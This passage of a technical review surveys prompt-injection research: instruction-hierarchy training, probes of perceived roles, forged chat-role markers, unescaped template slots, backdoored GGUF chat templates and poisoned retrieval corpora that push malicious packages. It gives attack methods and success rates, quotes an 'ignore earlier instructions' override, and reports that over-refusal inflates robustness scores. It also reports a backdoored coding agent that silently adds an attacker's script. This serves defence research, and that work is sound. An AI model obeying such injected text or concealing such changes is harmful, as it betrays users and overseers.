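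Each task starts with a higher-ranked message, a grading program in Python and an empty slot for lower-ranked text. The higher-ranked message might require the model to include the word "kiwi" in every reply, output valid JSON, or keep a PIN secret. These rules are deliberately easy to follow, so that a failure reflects how the model ranks instructions rather than its capability.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Each grader was a short program, which is harder to exploit than a grading model, whose mistakes the model in training might find and use. The program also remains valid whatever an attacker writes in the slot, because it only checks the higher-ranked rule. However, it can't grade conflicts that need judgment, including jailbreaks, so the dataset excludes them.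 A model wrote the skeletons and graders. The researchers kept a grader only if it could tell sample good answers from sample bad ones, then reviewed the tasks by hand.

During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails fills the slot. It proposes a message, receives feedback on whether the message made the current model break the rule, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times and receives its scores. Because the attacker always works against the latest version of that model, its attacks become harder as the model improves.

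A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. One of the four task families therefore contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message calls "not confidential". Refusing these requests counts as a failure. When the researchers left this family out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613. A model can therefore get a higher robustness score by refusing too much.

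Published training methods still distinguish fewer levels than the Model Spec. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a method for five levels. According to the paper, no earlier published method had handled more than three or four levels, and none had penalized serious violations more heavily than minor ones.

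### Results for GPT-5-Mini-R

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and named the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The training raised the model's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows selected scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
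| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's internal test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Prompt injection and role conflicts, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Harmless requests that resemble the training tasks | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests from another dataset, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
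| Chat replies compared with those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gain on conflicts between developer and user messages matters most for a harness like Codex, which puts its own rules in a developer message. The first three rows come from conversations that people wrote to attack earlier OpenAI models, so these gains extend beyond the simple training tasks.

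The perfect score on the internal injection test calls for some caution because the attacks were fixed in advance. On CyberSecEval 2, the gain was only three points. Guo and colleagues therefore paid 127 people to attack the models. They offered a bounty for success and let people revise their attacks as often as they liked. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against GPT-5-Mini-R, although they made about 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini and about 52 against GPT-5-Mini-R. That is a large improvement, but the tasks were of the same types as in training. In another test, an attacking model kept learning while GPT-5-Mini-R stayed fixed, and its attacks succeeded more and more often.

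The effect on helpfulness was mixed. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the share of unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model was no less helpful in those safety-related conversations. But its replies were slightly worse in ordinary chat (last two rows). The researchers call the loss of capability minimal, which is fair for science and mathematics but slightly understates the loss in chat.

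### Extra defences on a trained model

Developers often add warnings to a prompt, either instead of such training or in addition to it. Wallace and colleagues tried a system message that spelled out the ranking of roles. It was much less effective than training, though adding it to the trained model sometimes gave the best result.

Guo and colleagues tested five additions. Two change the prompt, either by repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked text (the "sandwich") or by stating the hierarchy in the system prompt. The other three use a second copy of the model to judge the reply, rewrite it, or choose the best of four replies. Most of the additions made GPT-5-Mini more robust, some with only a slight loss of capability. For GPT-5-Mini-R, small gains in robustness came with a greater loss of capability, and some additions made both worse.

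The researchers don't explain why. One likely reason is that a model already resolving about 94% of conflicts correctly has little room to improve, while a repeated rule or a second opinion can still make it change a correct answer to a wrong one. A team that wrote its warnings for an older model should probably retest them after switching to a newer one.

This result comes from fixed attacks. Against the paid attackers, who could adapt, having a second copy judge the replies lowered the attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. It also slowed the attacking model that kept learning.

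### Measuring which role a model perceives

A model may ignore a command in a web page because it recognizes the page as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks from its training. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (March 2026) argue that current models mostly do so for the second reason. They examined the models' internal activity to find out which role the models assign to a piece of text.

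Their instrument is a linear probe, like the one Bae and colleagues used to detect conflicts with memory, but with one output per role. A probe trained on normal conversations would be useless here. User messages have user markers and also sound like requests, so the probe could simply learn what requests sound like. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of neutral web text for each model and wrapped every passage in the markers of each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. It then estimates, for any token t,

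Userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the model's internal activity at that token. Toolness, Systemness and the scores for the other roles work in the same way.

The researchers then tested the probe on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, which uses OpenAI's harmony template. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had an average score of 85% for the reasoning role. When the researchers removed all role markers, the score was still 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, it was 85%, and the score for the user role was 2%. The probe was not trained on conversations, so the writing style must produce much the same internal signal as the marker does.

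They repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four models, this time putting everything inside tool markers. The table shows the scores for user-written text.

| Model | Userness, user markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

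The marker had some effect on this signal, but style clearly had a larger one. If the marker alone determined the signal, the middle column would be close to zero.

The evidence does not establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that role boundaries do not exist in the model's internal representation. A linear probe finds one direction in the model's activity, and style and markers both push activity along it, but the model could also record the marker somewhere the probe does not read. Ordinary injections in tool output succeeded in only 0% to 2% of attempts against most of the models in their agent test, so those models had some source of information that let them resist.

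Position had a similar effect to style. In gpt-oss-20b, unmarked text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% for Systemness, while a real system message inserted 100 tokens later scored 5%. Claude Code's list of skills comes in a system message after the user's prompt, so if Claude models worked the same way, the list would score very low for Systemness. Skill descriptions did come last in the ranking by Huang and colleagues, but they may rank low for other reasons, and the finding about position covers only one model.

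### Perceived role and attack success

Ye and colleagues used two kinds of attack to test whether misreading a role changes what a model does. In the first, a user message contained a harmful request and text written to resemble the model's own reasoning, which models are trained to act on without checking it again. Against six OpenAI models from 2025, this attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average, while standard attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time.

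The researchers then had another model rewrite the added text in ordinary prose while keeping the same argument. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the added text's average score for the reasoning role fell from 79% to 29%. Across the 626 attempts using both versions, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

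The second attack was an ordinary indirect injection. An agent running gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. The researchers put the same command in 212 frames, some claiming that the text came from a user or a tool, and some imitating role markers. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

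Frames that claim to come from a user might simply be more persuasive, so the researchers fitted a regression that accounts for the claimed role:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 × (claims to be user) − 0.64 × (claims to be tool)

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds, and the last two terms apply only to frames that make the claim. With the claimed role held constant, a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness is associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. The probe reads the input before the model writes anything, so Userness is measured before the attack succeeds or fails.

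The experiment doesn't fully establish that the perceived role causes the success, because the researchers changed the text, and a different frame may affect the model in several ways at once. A more direct test would keep the text the same and shift the model's activations along the role direction. Bae and colleagues used a similar method to steer a model toward its memory or the context.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, provide an independent check on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They adapted the role probe to measure Systemness and compared it with other internal signals on 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. They evaluated each signal by AUROC, the chance that the signal scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

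| Signal | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe (Systemness) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield, which learns to separate prompts with injections from clean ones, was better at spotting failed attacks. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves from the user's task to the injected text, was better at spotting successful ones. The role probe showed the same pattern, more weakly. Noticing an injection is evidently different from being influenced by it. Gupta and Tembey also cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues with Qwen3-8B. In 47.0% of the 634 turns where a probe had correctly detected an injection, the model explicitly recognized the risk but still took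 an action that was not defensive.

This check supports the link between perceived role and attack success, but not the claim that style outweighs the marker, because Gupta and Tembey put the task and the outside text in the same user message, where both had the same markers. They had also replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that sounded more authoritative, which could raise Systemness. The replacements make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. They probably don't explain the role probe's gap between successful and failed attacks, since that gap was larger on Qwen.

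### Recognizing attacks or perceiving roles

The difference between the two ways of resisting an injection matters most for new attacks. A model that perceives roles correctly should ignore a command in tool output however an attacker phrases it, while one that has memorized attacks resists only what looks familiar. As evidence of memorization, Ye and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who found that people who could revise their attacks often reached success rates near 100% against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. Ye and colleagues also cite studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

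A third possibility is that a model ignores a command because it doesn't serve the user's task, even if the model wasn't trained on similar attacks and the markers have little influence on it. Memorized phrases can't easily explain GPT-5-Mini-R's gains on unfamiliar kinds of conflict, but those gains don't show that the model identifies roles correctly either.

Putting the same sentence under different roles would help to tell these explanations apart. The table shows what role perception and memorization each predict.

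| Instruction | Under the user role | Under the tool role |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and unfamiliar, such as writing a summary as a numbered list | Both predict that the model follows it | Role perception: ignores it. Memorization: follows it |
| Legitimate but similar to known attacks, such as uploading a configuration file | Role perception: follows it. Memorization: hesitates or refuses | Both predict that the model ignores it |

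The instruction to use a numbered list is relevant to summarizing a page, so a model that rejects only irrelevant commands would follow it in tool output too. Benchmarks of familiar attacks test only the bottom right cell, where both explanations predict the same behavior.

Ye and colleagues suggest another test, applying the role probes before and after hierarchy training. If the training taught the model to perceive roles, user-like text in tool output should score much higher for Toolness afterwards. If only refusals increase, the training probably taught the model to recognize attacks. Researchers outside OpenAI could run this test because the IH-Challenge dataset and the gpt-oss models are public.

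Newer models complicate the argument. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a write-up last updated in June, report that the leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning. They think these models have learned to discount reasoning that does not sound like their own, which would still mean judging it by style. They give no measurements for this and can't apply their probes to models whose weights are closed.

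### What this means for code

None of these studies reports separate results for code. The training examples that Wallace and colleagues describe involve tasks such as writing poems, translating and answering questions from web pages. Guo and colleagues' tasks involve passwords, required words and output formats. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on web text and tested them on chats. Their agent had access to a command shell and a file of secrets, as a coding agent would, but its job was to summarize a web page. Gupta and Tembey's attacks include a malicious comment in a build file, and Gemma obeyed the comment once they strengthened its wording, but that is a single example.

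Style is a weak sign of where code came from. The developer could have pasted a Python function into the request, the model could have written it earlier, or a stranger could have committed it to the repository. This could make role markers more important. The researchers accepted the probes only after they accurately identified the marked role of neutral web text, so markers leave a clear signal even when style offers no clue. The same may be true of plain code.

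The natural language around the code, such as a comment, a bug report or a README, often addresses its reader directly, so a model could mistake it for a user's request even inside tool output. A model could also mistake text in the assistant's style for its own, since such text still scored 85% to 98% for the assistant role when the researchers put it inside tool markers. Coding agents often reread their earlier comments and notes from files, which someone else may have edited.

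Roles can also cause problems in coding agents without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one, which is dangerous when a user's command can authorize an action. They also speculate that coding agents often abandon their plans because harnesses store the plans as tool output, which models have learned in training to treat as temporary information.

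Researchers could run a test on code with the existing method almost unchanged. They would take functions, comments, commit messages and setup guides from real projects, put each under the user, assistant and tool roles, and compare the probe's scores. They would also need to add the developer role, which is not among the five roles Ye and colleagues measured.

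## Forged role markers and tampered templates

Role markers can help a model tell instructions from data only if outsiders cannot write them. But every marker has a text form, which an attacker can put in a web page or source file. An application can also let forged markers in by pasting an outsider's text into a prompt template unchanged. A chat template is also a small program, which a stranger may have edited before the developer downloaded it. The edited template then produces genuine markers with some of the attacker's text between them.

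### Reserved tokens and text that looks like them

Harmony's start marker is token 200006, which people write as a short text string in documentation and template files. Suppose the documentation page in the timeout example contained the strings that end a tool message and start a user message, followed by an order to install the companion package. Whether the model receives a real change of role depends on how the server tokenizes the page.

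Chat templates usually join all the messages into one string before tokenization. If the tokenizer recognizes reserved tokens anywhere in that string, it converts forged markers in a message into the same tokens as the template's own markers. The server has to distinguish them before joining the text, for example by tokenizing each message separately with reserved-token recognition turned off and inserting the template's markers as token IDs. A forged marker then becomes several ordinary tokens that spell it out.

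| How the server builds the input | What a forged marker in a tool result becomes |
|---|---|
| Joins all the text, then recognizes reserved tokens anywhere in it | The reserved token, identical to a genuine marker |
| Converts each message as ordinary text and adds the reserved tokens itself | Ordinary tokens that spell the marker |
| Serves a model whose markers are readable words | The same ordinary tokens as a genuine marker |

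Some models label speakers with readable words such as "USER", as Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *Separator Injection Attack* (2025). An ordinary chat transcript in a log file can accidentally act as an injection on these models. Coding assistants are especially likely to come across role markers, because a chat application's repository may contain them in its templates, tests and logs. A filter that deleted the markers would also damage legitimate code.

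Results from the same study show how much the reserved token matters. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B a user's request followed by an attacker's instruction, with and without forged markers. They also broke up the markers with extra characters so that the tokenizer would read them as ordinary text. Each row below averages the results for two of the attacker's goals.

| Goal of the attack | No marker | Intact markers | Broken-up markers |
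|---|---|---|---|
| Leak a secret or the system prompt | 4% | 61% | 9% to 13% |
| Make the model output the attacker's text | 35% | 71% | 51% to 55% |

The leaking attacks added only a user marker before the attacker's instruction, and most of the marker's effect disappeared when it was broken up so that the tokenizer no longer recognized it. The other attacks also added an invented assistant reply. They kept about half of their gain with broken-up markers, but some of that may be due to the invented reply.

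Another of their experiments suggests why a user marker is so effective. Four models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, received two harmless tasks at once, in both possible orders. The researchers measured

position bias = share of first tasks followed − share of second tasks followed

which is 1 if a model follows only the first task and −1 if it follows only the second. The average was 0.25 when a line break separated the tasks and −0.91 when a user marker did, so the models nearly always dropped the first task. They had learned from chat data to answer the latest user message. An attacker who can forge a user message after the developer's request therefore gains the authority of the user role and also benefits from this habit.

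### Forged markers in tool output

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested forged markers in tool output, where a coding assistant is most likely to encounter them. In InjecAgent, one of the paper's two benchmarks for agents that call tools, a tool returns output containing an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction, often by calling another tool. Attackers use these instructions either to do direct harm or to steal data.

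AgentDojo gives the agent a simulated environment with emails, calendar entries and web pages, and hides the attacker's text in them. Each run pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, which gives a utility score, and another checks whether it completed the attacker's, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark covers banking, office work, Slack and travel, but not programming. The ChatInject experiments left out office work.

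The plain attack was an order to ignore all earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's request. ChatInject used the same words but put the order between forged system markers and the request between forged user markers, in the target model's format. The difference between the two success rates therefore measures the effect of the markers. The table lists the plain attack first.

| Model | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
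|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8.5% → 39.4% | 17.5% → 54.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% → 14.2% | 0.3% → 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.1% → 79.4% | 1.0% → 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% → 57.3% | 0.3% → 20.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.7% → 67.4% | 5.9% → 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% → 17.7% | 6.1% → 19.3% |
| Average | 15.13% → 45.90% | 5.18% → 32.05% |

A model that resists plain injections can still be very vulnerable to forged markers. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b almost never carried out plain injected requests, but it carried out half of those with forged markers. Forged markers had little effect on Grok-2 on InjecAgent, probably because its template has few role markers to imitate. Llama 4's low attack success rates on AgentDojo may partly reflect weak ability. An attack only counts if the agent completes every step, and Llama 4 completed 22.8% of the users' tasks when it was not under attack.

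Failed attacks can also keep a model from completing the user's task. Without an attack, gpt-oss-120b completed 66.7% of the users' tasks, but with the plain injection it completed only 19.6%, because it made unnecessary tool calls and stopped too early.

The researchers also tried a longer injection, an invented conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree to the attacker's request. It succeeded in 52.33% of InjecAgent attempts on average when each message had forged markers around it, and in about 8% when the speakers were identified by plain-text labels. On AgentDojo, however, the conversation was less successful against Llama 4 and Kimi K2 than the short attack with forged markers.

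### What the model has to recognize

Outside companies hosted the models in these tests, so the results reflect both each model's behavior and whatever the host's tokenizer did to the forged markers. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed 57.2% of injections with its own markers and at most 0.3% with any other model's markers, which suggests that the exact markers matter. The host turning the forged markers into reserved tokens would explain this gap, but a model could also be this sensitive to exact spelling.

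On AgentDojo, Chang and colleagues changed a random 10% of the characters in the markers, and the attacks still succeeded more often than the plain version against all three models they tested. Some of the shorter markers probably came through intact, so this does not prove that the models responded to the damaged ones. Replacing the letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets almost eliminated the effect. For gpt-oss-120b, the success rate fell from 51.4% to 0.3%, the same as for the plain attack. The tokenizer converts these lookalike markers into completely different tokens.

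The researchers then attacked GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose makers do not publish their templates. They borrowed the markers of seven open models and tried each set on both benchmarks. In 31 of the 42 combinations, the attack with borrowed markers succeeded more often than the plain attack. The markers of gpt-oss raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%, and those of Google's Gemma 3 raised it against Grok-3 on InjecAgent from 2.3% to 50.9%. Against Gemini on AgentDojo, however, five of the seven sets of markers lowered the rate.

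The paper concludes that many closed models have templates similar to those of their open relatives. The result for GPT-4o fits this conclusion, but on InjecAgent, Grok-3 responded much more strongly to Gemma's markers than to Grok-2's. Models may instead have seen other companies' markers in their training data, where documentation and code for chat applications are common.

### ChatInject against existing defenses

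The researchers tested five defenses on Qwen3 and Grok-3. Three changed the prompt: one warned the model about injections, one marked the boundaries of tool output, and one repeated the user's request after that output. With any of these three in place, the forged-marker attacks still succeeded more often than the plain attack did without a defense. These defenses were therefore insufficient, but measuring how much each one reduced the success of the forged markers would require a comparison with the same attack on an undefended agent.

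The other two defenses were separate detectors that scan each tool result before the model reads it. They made every kind of attack succeed less often, but the agents also completed fewer of the users' tasks. One reason is that a detector removes the whole tool result when it finds something suspicious. In the timeout example, the assistant would lose the documentation it had looked up as well as the injected instruction.

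The detectors also caught the invented conversation more often when it used forged markers instead of plain labels. They seem to respond more to the markers than to the persuasive content, so an attacker who expects a detector may do better without markers.

### Models that obey without forged markers

Some models obey injections even without forged markers. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Fisher, an independent researcher, described about 5,000 injection attempts on 42 models. In the basic test, a tool returned a weather report with an added instruction to reply with a harmless code word. He tried six styles of forged marker and versions with none, and ran each version six times per model.

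Claude Opus 5 obeyed the instruction all six times when it came in a genuine user message, and ignored it all six times when it appeared as plain text in tool output. With Llama 3-style markers, the model obeyed five times out of six. It never obeyed the same wording without the markers. Claude is unlikely to use Llama's reserved tokens, so it was probably reacting to text that resembled a role change. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer roles partly from style.

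Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, obeyed the injected instruction in 80 of 90 trials. It also obeyed the version without markers, so an attacker doesn't need markers against it. Gemma 3 4B resisted all six styles in all 90 trials and still answered the weather question correctly, so it had not just ignored the tool result.

For the 16 larger models, it mattered more whether they could obey the order and still do the user's task. With calm wording in both cases, they obeyed an order to include a code word in their answer in 85 of 96 attempts, but an order to write only the code word in just 33 of 96. Many possible attacks on a coding assistant also add something to the user's task, such as an order to install an extra package.

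Six trials are too few to rank models, and nobody has independently checked the results. Fisher found and corrected four errors in his scoring and design. The code word may also have been too obvious. Qwen3.5 identified the injection in its reasoning in 62 of 86 trials but obeyed it in 39 of those 62, apparently because it guessed that obeying was the expected response.

### Unescaped values in an application's template

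Forged markers can also enter through the application's own prompt template. Many developers build prompts with template engines designed for web pages. In these engines, a template has fixed text and slots for values such as a retrieved document. Handlebars, one of these engines, supplies the default prompt format of Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for AI applications. Its standard slots escape characters that have a special meaning in HTML, which stops an outsider from adding code to a web page. Its raw slots insert the value unchanged.

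Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, tested whether the standard slot also stops forged role markers. The slot rewrites angle brackets, so it breaks any marker that contains them. Square brackets, colons and the hash signs of Markdown headings have no special meaning in HTML, so markers that use only these pass through unchanged. This part of the result can be checked without running a language model, because it depends only on which characters the slot rewrites.

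Rashidi measured the consequences in 5,760 trials on four models. The prompts covered 16 scenarios, two of them code reviews, and contained a secret the model had to protect. The attacker controlled only the text in the slot and tried to make the model abandon its task or reveal the secret. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini abandoned its task.

| Style of marker | Markers that survive escaping | Success, raw slot | Success, escaped slot |
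|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| "Human" and "Assistant" labels with colons | All | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, an early OpenAI format | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | None | 94% | 75% |

Escaping helped only against markers that it could at least partly break. The large fall for Llama 3 markers amounts to only about seven of the 16 scenarios, because Rashidi ran the same prompts three times at a temperature of zero.

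Attacks with forged markers were often less successful than a plain instruction, which worked 88% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because Rashidi also changed the markers around the developer's own instructions to match each style. Clear markers around the legitimate text may have helped GPT-4o mini detect where that text ended, especially when escaping had broken the attacker's copies of them.

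The model mattered much more than the slot. Across all marker styles, GPT-3.5 Turbo abandoned its task in 97% of trials with the raw slot and 91% with the escaped one. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 96% and 94%. Neither attack succeeded more than rarely against Claude Haiku 4.5.

In these tests, the application sent the whole prompt, including the developer's rules, as one user message, so the models could not use their training on separate roles. Rashidi also explains that the forged markers reached the models as ordinary text. The raw slot would probably be more dangerous on a server that recognizes reserved tokens anywhere in a prompt, as the results for Llama 3 8B also indicate.

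Rashidi calls escaping harmless and recommends leaving it on, but that doesn't work well for code because Handlebars also rewrites quotation marks, ampersands and equals signs. Even a simple argument like `timeout=10` would reach the model altered. Developers of coding assistants therefore have a good reason to choose the raw slot, which lets every style of marker through. Rashidi also recommends neutralizing only the markers that the model in use has, which suits code better.

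### Chat templates as programs

Developers write most chat templates in Jinja2, a templating language with conditions and loops. Templates need these features to handle tool calls or optional reasoning, but they also let a template add its own text. The server runs the template for every request.

The risk mainly concerns models that developers download and run themselves. Many come as GGUF files, which contain both the model's weights and its chat template. The companies that train the models typically publish the full-size weights, and volunteers produce the compressed GGUF versions that most people use. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files with 3,130 distinct templates, according to Fogel and colleagues. Anyone who republishes a model can edit the template without changing the weights. With a closed model, the provider applies the template, so the developer has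 to trust the provider.

Two studies from February 2026 tested backdoors in chat templates. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that starts when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In *BadTemplate*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, the altered template adds the same hidden rule to every system prompt, and the model has to detect the trigger. In the backdoor by Fogel and colleagues, the template itself searches the user's message for the trigger. If it finds the trigger, it adds the attacker's instruction. Otherwise, it produces the same prompt as the original template.

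Wang and colleagues used text classification, where the hidden rule told the model to assign a certain label whenever the trigger word appeared. In a sentiment test with two labels, Llama 3.1 70B obeyed in 99.6% of cases. An unaffected model would have chosen that label half of the time. With six product categories, Llama obeyed in only 35.6% of cases. The researchers could not edit the templates of three other models, including GPT-4o mini, so they put the rule directly in the system prompt, where it worked in at least 91% of cases on every dataset. This shows that these models obey such a rule, but it doesn't test delivering the rule through an altered file.

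Fogel and colleagues edited the templates of 18 open models so that a trigger would activate a hidden instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. Without the trigger, the models answered factual questions about as well as before. When the trigger appeared, their average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%.

They also tested OpenHands, a coding agent, with a model made for it. The trigger was an ordinary phrase that a developer might use when asking for finishing touches. In the five runs with the phrase, the agent did the requested work but also made the web page load a script from the attacker's server, and it did not mention this change in its explanation. The five runs without the phrase showed nothing unusual. A developer who tried the model on a few tasks would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

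This attack can work even on a model that distinguishes roles correctly. The attacker's text arrives between genuine system markers, so a model that respects the instruction hierarchy should follow it. Defenses that look for instructions in tool output do not help. On AgentDojo, marking the boundaries of tool output made no measurable difference, because the attacker's instruction was in the system message. With the trigger, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 69% against gpt-oss-20b and 19% against Qwen3-8B. The Qwen model often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning, so its lower rate is not good evidence of resistance.

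### Authorship and provenance

Altered templates are easier to inspect than altered weights because they are readable text, but few people read them. Hugging Face's automated checks on uploaded models found nothing wrong with the altered files in either study. Those checks look for malware and unsafe program code, whereas these templates use only normal features of the template language. Wang and colleagues also tried using a language model to detect malicious templates, but it caught only a small fraction.

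Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from a downloaded file and comparing it with the one the original developer published. This would reveal both kinds of backdoor. Comparing the finished prompts for a few test messages is less reliable, because a template whose backdoor needs a trigger produces normal prompts until the trigger appears.

The comparison will also flag harmless edits, which are common. Companies add their own system prompts, and programmers repair faults like the mislabeled tool results that made a model repeat the same call. Scanning for suspicious patterns would raise fewer false alarms, but an attacker can disguise the pattern. Fogel and colleagues therefore argue for controlling who may write a template and keeping a verifiable record of where it came from, and against restricting what templates can do. Some software projects already keep such records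 with cryptographic signatures.

GGUF files currently have no such record. Until they do, a team can review a template once, store it with its own code, and have the server load that copy instead of the one in the downloaded file. Any later change would then go through the same review as other code. A signature alone would not be enough, since it shows who wrote a template but not whether it is safe. When Fogel and colleagues wrote their paper, they had reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix.

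## False documentation as injected content

False documentation doesn't need the extra authority that forged role markers and altered templates give an attacker's instruction. Suppose an attacker edits the networking library's page in the timeout example so that its sample code sets the timeout and also turns off the check of the server's identity. The page contains no instructions to the model, and it arrives as tool output, the role with the least authority. A model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly will treat the page as information and probably copy the sample, because the assistant looked up the page to learn how to set a timeout. The formal rule by Guo and colleagues also allows this, since no higher-ranked message forbids turning off the check.

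*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) uses the term data injection for malicious data that does not explicitly tell the agent to do anything. The false data can end up in a tool's arguments or in the final answer. The agent may also decide to act on it, for example when it searches for an installation guide and follows what it finds.

### From a corpus to finished code

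In retrieval-augmented code generation, a system searches a collection of code or documentation (the corpus) and adds the best matches to the prompt. Most of the systems studied find matches by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

| Step | What the system does | What the attacker must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Splits documents into segments and stores an embedding of each | Publish the false text where the system's operator collects documents |
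| Query | Converts the developer's request into an embedding | Anticipate roughly what developers will ask |
| Ranking | Finds the closest segments, and may reorder them with a second model | Match the request better than honest text does |
| Insertion | Copies the top few segments into the prompt | Stay above the cutoff and get past any filter |
| Generation | Has the model write code from the request and the segments | Get the model to prefer the false text to honest segments and its own knowledge |

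Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, write the process as three functions. For a request q and a corpus C,

R = Retrieve(q, C, K)

E = Rerank(q, R, k)

y = LLM(q, E)

where R contains the K closest segments, E the k segments that reach the prompt, and y the generated code. An attack with a poisoned segment p succeeds only if p is in E and y contains the intended flaw, so

P(success) = P(p in E) × P(flaw in y, given p in E)

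This formula does not include the share of the corpus that the attacker controls. Ranking compares each segment with the request, so a single false page among millions can be retrieved if no accurate page matches better. The page causes harm only if someone then installs the package or runs the code.

### Documentation that recommends a malicious package

In *ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025), the attacker can add documents to a corpus but can't change existing ones, and doesn't know what developers will ask. The researchers therefore prepared the attack on 80% of a set of real programming questions and tested it on the other 20%. They added a string of meaningless characters to ordinary code documents, which brought the documents' embeddings closer to likely questions. They also added a comment beside the import line that recommended a package with a similar name, for reasons such as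 security or stability. An attack counted as successful if the model's code imported that package.

| Library imitated | Share of corpus poisoned | Poisoned segments in the top ten | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | 0.15% | 7.4 | 67.7% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| pandas (Python) | 0.21% | 6.9 | 36.0% | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| requests (Python), misspelled | 0.02% | 5.3 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
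| scraper (Rust) | 0.27% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 67.3% | 95.9% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | 2.81% | 1.7 | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.1% |

The abstract reports success rates above 50% for matplotlib and seaborn, another plotting library. In the main results, only one of the six target models, GPT-4o mini, exceeded 50% for matplotlib, and the average was about 26%. For seaborn, the only fake name that exceeded 50% on any of the six models contained the word "malware". That name succeeded in 20% to 53% of requests, so an obvious warning in the name evidently did not prevent the attack. However, the seaborn figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests there were only 15 test questions.

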